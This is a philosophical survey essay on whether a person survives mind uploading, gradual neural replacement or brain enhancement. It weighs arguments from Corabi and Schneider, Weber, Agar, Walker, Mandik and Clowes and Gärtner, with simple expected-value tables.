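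Wiley and Koene call any cutoff arbitrary. They also reject a gradual blend, in which a brain built slightly further away might contain 30% of the old person and 70% of a new one, even though its atoms are arranged in exactly the same way. They prefer the simpler theory that neither distance nor speed matters. They suspect that a few microns seem safe only because we cannot see them, and ask whether much smaller aliens would put the cutoff somewhere else.

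One of their supporting points is weaker. They say that the tiny shifts involved in slow replacement add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. The arithmetic is right, since about 86 billion neurons each shifting by 10 to 100 microns would move a total of 860 to 8,600 kilometres. But the sum of the parts' movements is not the distance the whole has moved. If a thousand people in a queue each step forward one metre, their movements add up to a kilometre, but the queue has moved only one metre.

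Wiley and Koene wrongly list the 2012 paper among works that favour gradual replacement over copying. Corabi and Schneider are pessimists about both, so they could accept Wiley and Koene's whole argument that the two are equivalent and conclude that nobody survives either. They would reject only the final recommendation, to treat both as survival because a book or song remains the same through many copies. That reasoning assumes that a person is a type, which Corabi and Schneider deny.

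Weber rejects the claim that speed is irrelevant and uses a simple model to explain why. Suppose an object has 100 equal parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become properly incorporated. The level of immanent causation is the share of the object's next state that incorporated parts produce. If someone replaces *r* parts per unit of time, where *r* is at most 33, then once the process is under way, 3*r* parts are not yet incorporated at any moment, and the level is 100 − 3*r* per cent.

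| Parts replaced per unit of time | Parts still settling in | Incorporated parts | Immanent causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97 | 97% |
| 5 | 15 | 85 | 85% |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 100 | 0 | 0% |

If ten parts are replaced per unit of time, none of the original parts is left after ten units, but 70 of the replacements have already become incorporated. An object could in this way lose all its original matter and still be the same object.

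Weber concludes that gradual replacement involves one piece of mental hardware, which slowly turns from tissue into silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy each involve two. If a person survives as long as the hardware that supports their mental life does, they survive only the gradual procedure. Weber thinks a view of this kind is arguably the standard one. Many who identify a person with a living organism could accept this result, because replacing the neurons need not kill the rest of the body.

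Weber's argument depends heavily on incorporation, and Weber assumes that it takes time and that silicon can achieve it. A pessimist could reply that silicon never becomes a true part of a living brain, which is close to Wang's position. It is also unclear what Weber should say about neurons running in a distant computer, since the argument describes chips inside a hybrid brain.

Weber accepts that somewhere between slow and instant replacement there must be either a sharp cutoff or a range of cases with no definite answer about survival. Trees and cars have the same problem, so it is no special reason to doubt the distinction for people. Wiley and Koene anticipate a comparison with heaps of sand, and reply that everybody agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute about uploading is over whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. That reply is fair against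 someone who merely points to vagueness, but it doesn't work against Weber, who argues separately that they differ. Weber suggests that the feeling that I must either wake up or not comes from imagining the case from the inside, where we cannot picture half having an experience.

So Weber agrees with Corabi and Schneider about scanning but not about replacement. Goldwater would add that surviving replacement is not surviving an *upload*, because nothing has to leave the body. Weber calls this a verbal issue, and it probably is one as far as the word goes. But Goldwater's point is also practical, because a person whose neurons are all silicon is a cyborg with a mechanical brain in one place, and that brain can no more travel down a telephone line than a sheet of paper can. If she later wanted to move to a computer in another city by having someone scan and destroy her new brain, the discontinuity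 argument would apply again.

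## What the chapter means for someone deciding whether to upload or enhance the brain

The chapter gives very little practical advice. Corabi and Schneider conclude that people have good reason to doubt they would survive either kind of uploading, so anyone who wants to go on living should not count on it. None of the five sections is about brain enhancement, and the passages later writers cite by page are all about uploading. Schneider's advice on implants comes from later work, some of it written with Corabi.

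### From "you probably do not survive" to suicide

Clowes and Gärtner read the chapter much more bluntly, as implying that anyone who volunteers for an upload "is really committing suicide". The reasoning is that the scanner destroys the woman's brain, and whoever is in the computer is neither her nor a continuation of her, so she has died from a procedure she chose. The claim about continuation is essential, because otherwise she might continue in the upload as Ally the embryo does in her twins.

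Schneider has used the word herself. The day before a 2016 conference on her work in Lisbon, the science magazine Nautilus quoted her as saying that uploading would be suicide and not a route to digital immortality. She recommended biological enhancements "and perhaps cryogenics" instead. (She also said that an upload wouldn't be conscious, although later in the same interview she thought it too early to tell whether machines could be.)

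Calling uploading "suicide" overstates the chapter's conclusion that the person *probably* does not survive. It is also an odd word for the act of someone trying not to die. A patient who is killed by a quack's tonic he hoped would cure him has made a terrible mistake, but most people would not call it suicide. Whether uploading would even be a mistake depends partly on what the person stood to lose.

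### A small chance of a very long life

Doubt about surviving an upload is not enough reason to decide against it. Suppose a healthy woman expects to live another 40 years, and thinks an upload has a 5% chance of preserving her, in which case she would live another 1,000 years. Even if she agrees with Corabi and Schneider that she would probably die, uploading gives her an average of 50 more years (5% of 1,000), compared with 40 if she doesn't upload.

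If someone has *L* years left and would get *G* years from a successful upload, uploading gives them more expected years when their chance of surviving it is greater than *L*/*G*. For this woman, that threshold is 4%.

Most people would still refuse a 95% chance of immediate death, and they need not be confused, because the calculation gives the nine-hundredth extra year the same value as the first. Someone more cautious might value a life by the square root of its length, so a life would have to be four times as long to be worth twice as much. The break-even chance is then the square root of *L*/*G*, which is 20% for the healthy woman.

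| Person (illustration only) | Years left without uploading | Years if the upload works | Break-even chance, all years equal | Break-even chance, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 20% |
| Patient with a year to live | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Patient with a month to live | 1/12 | 1,000 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| Healthy adult with far better medicine | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 32% |

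A dying patient has much less to lose, so even a cautious one might accept long odds. In the introduction to Blackford and Broderick, Broderick asks whether such a person would really prefer to die, but also points out that a slow death from disease or senility might destroy too many brain cells for a scan to be any use. The procedure may therefore be least able to help the patients with the least to lose.

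The decision also depends on the alternatives. Taveira's thesis *From Carbon to Silicon* (2025), which defends survival through uploading, starts with someone dying after a car crash who must choose between an upload and a dangerous brain transplant. Corabi and Schneider would presumably choose the transplant, which they regard as a clear case of continuation.

Corabi and Schneider don't estimate the chance of survival. To advise everybody against uploading, they would have to argue either that the chance is far below the point where the expected benefit equals the expected loss, or that nobody should risk a good life at such odds, however large the possible benefit. They would also have to assume that everyone considering uploading wants to survive herself. If someone mainly wants her novel finished and her friends looked after, an upload might be enough.

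Schneider seems to regard the chance of surviving an upload as close to zero. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the science writer Horgan, she imagines learning that a brain tumour will kill her within a month. She might then take "a leap of faith" on some brain chips, but she is convinced that uploading would only create a doppelganger. Her choice is reasonable given her confidence, but the chapter's arguments don't support that much confidence, because they rest on intuitions about how objects persist and on a disputed claim that people persist in the same way.

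### Agar's wager and the case for caution

Nicholas Agar's chapter, which follows Corabi and Schneider's in the book, argues for caution, using an argument he had already made in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011). It concerns consciousness, not identity. The philosopher John Searle holds that a computer only manipulates symbols and understands nothing, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to think. People who upload gain enormously if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, they die and a mindless machine replaces them, whereas people who refuse stay alive either way.

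Agar thinks that even someone 80% confident that Kurzweil is right should refuse to upload. By ordinary expected value, this is correct only if life as an upload is worth less than 1.25 times the life she would keep, because 80% of 1.25 is 1. It seems strange to value an upload's life so little when it might last for thousands of years with a vastly improved mind.

Agar defends it partly by arguing that the person may have more to lose. Before anyone can upload a brain, medicine may reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. People offered uploading might then already expect to live for a thousand years, with implants that improve their minds but leave their brains in control. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some terminally ill people if it became available before these medical advances.

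Agar also argues that huge gains are worth less to us than their size suggests. Most people would not swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average. Similarly, moderate enhancements might be enough to let people learn languages easily and play better bridge, and few of us have desires that only a planet-sized intellect could satisfy. Radically enhanced people might even stop caring about what they now value most. Agar suspects that parents would find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them.

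The point about children is the best of these because it gives a reason to think a successful upload could be worse than staying as we are. Otherwise, the wager depends heavily on the thousand-year life. A healthy person today with 40 years left would have much less to lose, and an 80% chance of survival would look like a good bet under either rule in the table.

Corabi and Schneider's doubts make the wager easier to defend. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the upload would be conscious, and a 25% chance that a conscious upload would be her. Her chance of survival is 80% of 25%, or 20%, so uploading is worthwhile only if it offers a life more than five times as valuable as the one she has. But Agar also asks for modesty, because intelligent people disagree about whether machines can think. They disagree about personal identity too, so a modest person who doubts that uploading works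 should still leave some chance that it does.

### Walker on what is worth losing

Mark Walker, another contributor to the book, defends uploading. In 2011 he granted that an upload preserves only the type, the way a new copy of *Hamlet* preserves the play. Someone deciding whether to upload would then have to weigh the benefits against losing the original.

Walker imagines powerful aliens telling you that within twelve hours a massive stroke will destroy many of your memories and leave you fit only for fairly mindless work. The aliens cannot prevent the stroke, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of you may live. Most people Walker asked preferred the replica to survive, even though most of those asked about a teleporter that destroys and rebuilds the traveller would not use it.

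Walker argues that the teleporter saves only three weeks in a spaceship, too little to make up for losing the original, while avoiding the stroke is worth much more. On this view, uploading could be worth the loss too, since it offers backup copies in case of accidents, new senses such as infrared vision, and a memory that can grow with the hardware.

A pessimist can reply that people who choose the replica are choosing to die, whether they realise it or not. Walker tries to rule out unselfish motives by stipulating that you care only about yourself and would rather live with the stroke than die. But people answering an informal question may not have set aside their concern for their families and their work.

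Corabi and Schneider reject the idea that people are abstract in the way a novel is, because it "violates deep intuitions we have about the nature of persons" (pp. 139–40). Mandik (2015), who quotes this in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, calls it their only objection and gives it little weight, since nobody can independently check whether such intuitions are reliable. Answers to Walker's stroke case are also intuitions, and they support the opposite view, so neither side can settle the question by appealing to intuition alone.

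Walker also suggests using practical ethics to choose between metaphysical views that are otherwise equally well supported. If the law treated every replica as a new person, a murderer who expected to survive copying could kill a rival, step into a replicator and come out legally innocent. This is a good reason to hold replicas responsible for what their originals did, but a parliament could pass such a law without deciding whether the originals survive copying.

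### Could the belief be useful even if it is false?

Mandik thinks optimists and pessimists have reached a stalemate, and asks what happens to people who hold each view. Suppose Mary believes people can survive through backups and Bob does not. Mary makes copies of herself, which behave as she did and so make more copies. They are stored in different places, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Bob stays in one body, and one accident can kill him.

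Mandik says the copies inherit Mary's "quasi-belief", a state that plays roughly the same causal role as her belief, whether or not it is a real belief. He uses this term to avoid assuming that the copies have minds. The quasi-belief spreads because it leads to copying, and it would spread in the same way if Mary died in her first scan.

People who demand less detail in a copy have a further advantage because their files are smaller. Mandik cites one estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> bits for a human brain, and another of about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits for a rough record of someone's memories, mannerisms and attitudes. The storage needed for one brain could hold about 125 of these rough records. This ought to worry an optimist, because competition for storage would favour people willing to count the crudest copy as themselves, and their success wouldn't show that such a copy is enough for survival.

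Mandik also asks whether this advantage makes the belief rational, and cautiously answers that it is not unreasonable to care about a line of uploads much as people already care about their children, adopted children, books, species and favourite teams. That is fair, but parents do not expect to survive as their children. Mary's belief may benefit her copies but lead to her own death.

Mandik borrows a case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which biological humans refuse to upload before a wave of radiation kills everything on Earth. Their refusal looks foolish mainly because they are going to die anyway. They are in the same position as the patient with a month to live, where even a convinced pessimist with slight doubts might upload.

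### Enhancing a brain without leaving it

The discontinuity argument gives someone little reason to refuse a brain chip that improves her memory, because the chip doesn't require her to jump from her skull to a distant computer. Schneider's warnings about enhancement therefore have to rest on other grounds.

In her book *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design. She tells Horgan that customers can buy "Human Calculator" for extraordinary mathematical ability or "Zen Garden" for the meditative states of a Zen master. Another product, "Merge", would gradually move all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider fears "brain drain", her term for replacing so much of your brain that you kill yourself. She says that, to be safe, she would stick to slow, biological enhancements.

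Someone who enhances their brain step by step may find no obvious point at which to stop. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, describes a customer who gets a chip for working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then more. She asks when the customer stops being the same person. She wants individuals and the wider culture, not AI companies, to make these decisions.

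The 2021 chapter separates two things that enthusiasts expect from uploading. One is a better mind and the other is a longer life for the person who already exists. Schneider and Corabi are more hopeful about improving minds, but a procedure could produce a brilliant mind and still end the life of the patient who paid for it. They name three warning signs:

- **Extent:** rewriting all of someone's memories or adding new senses is more worrying than a small change.
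- **Speed:** a sudden change is more worrying than the same change over many years.
- **Material:** moving from biological tissue to silicon is more worrying than staying with tissue.

Corabi and Schneider do not claim to know how much enhancement a person could survive. Schneider thinks that, for all we know, a single implant could break psychological continuity badly enough to end a person's life. She and Corabi deny that psychological continuity is *enough* for survival, but they seem to think it may be necessary, since they treat losing too much of it as a threat. If so, brain injuries, dementia, and a drug that changed someone's character overnight should raise the same worry. An enhancement would not be safe just because it kept the brain biological.

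The chip test addresses a separate danger, that the patient might lose consciousness. Surgeons would replace part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip and check whether the experience continued normally. If it did, Schneider and Corabi would conclude that consciousness can extend into artificial parts. If the test failed repeatedly, even with better chips and other materials such as carbon nanotubes, they would suspect that such implants could never support consciousness.

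If chips repeatedly failed to replace the neural basis of consciousness, that would limit enhancement as well as uploading. Many researchers think that this basis includes attention and working memory, which handle only about four chunks of information at a time. If chips could not replace those systems, a patient with a vast digital memory might still be able to attend to only a little of it at once.

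The result would be hard to know. Agar had already imagined replacing the part of a brain that does arithmetic and asking the patient whether multiplying 5 by 5 felt any different. The patient might notice nothing even if the chip had no conscious thoughts, because the rest of the mind would still receive the answer. Agar compares a series of such replacements to having Alzheimer's disease with a perfect electronic assistant, where the person's mind shrinks but every task still gets done.

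The test could detect a chip that visibly disrupts experience, but a chip that copies the old tissue's output exactly is harder to detect. The patient would report that all was well whatever had happened to their experience. Chalmers would accept the report because he finds it implausible that consciousness could fade while someone sincerely insists that nothing has changed, but anyone who shares Searle's doubts would not. Even a convincing pass would show only that someone was conscious after the operation, not that it was the same person.

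### Uploading through everyday devices

Clowes and Gärtner describe an alternative to the scanner, in which a mind gradually becomes digital through a phone and its apps. Their alternative builds on the extended mind theory, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. In the theory's best-known example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum. He always has the notebook with him, can easily consult it and trusts its contents, so it does for him what memory does for other people.

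Clowes and Gärtner give Otto a smartphone instead. They call the gradual shift "slow continuous uploading" and describe three ways it could affect things that matter to who we are. Digital records can support the story people tell about their own lives, trackers and planners can help them govern their behaviour, and tools can become part of their skills, as design software does for an architect.

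Clowes and Gärtner imagine a woman named Theseia, who relies on such systems throughout her life. As she ages, the systems support more of her fading abilities, and software fulfils many of her commitments. Eventually her body dies, and an AI system keeps her digital parts running. Clowes and Gärtner compare her to a caterpillar, which largely dissolves inside the chrysalis but is still the same individual as the butterfly. They claim only that nobody has yet ruled out her survival.

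Schneider and Corabi reply that today's devices are too weakly integrated with the brain for a person to survive in them. They also argue that even if a mind extends into a device, it doesn't follow that its owner survives there. Those who think Theseia survives could follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and deny that consciousness has a central core for her to leave behind. But Clowes and Gärtner admit that her digital parts, which once only supplemented a living brain, would have to start working as an independent being. The comparison with a caterpillar becoming a butterfly doesn't help much here, because the caterpillar's living matter goes into making the butterfly, whereas Theseia's brain contributes nothing after she dies.

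Slow uploading is still a far better bet than a destructive scan. A healthy woman who steps into the scanner risks losing 40 years of life, while Theseia keeps her brain and loses none of the life she would have had anyway. Even if she were 99% sure that the software would not be her, she would have no reason to switch it off.
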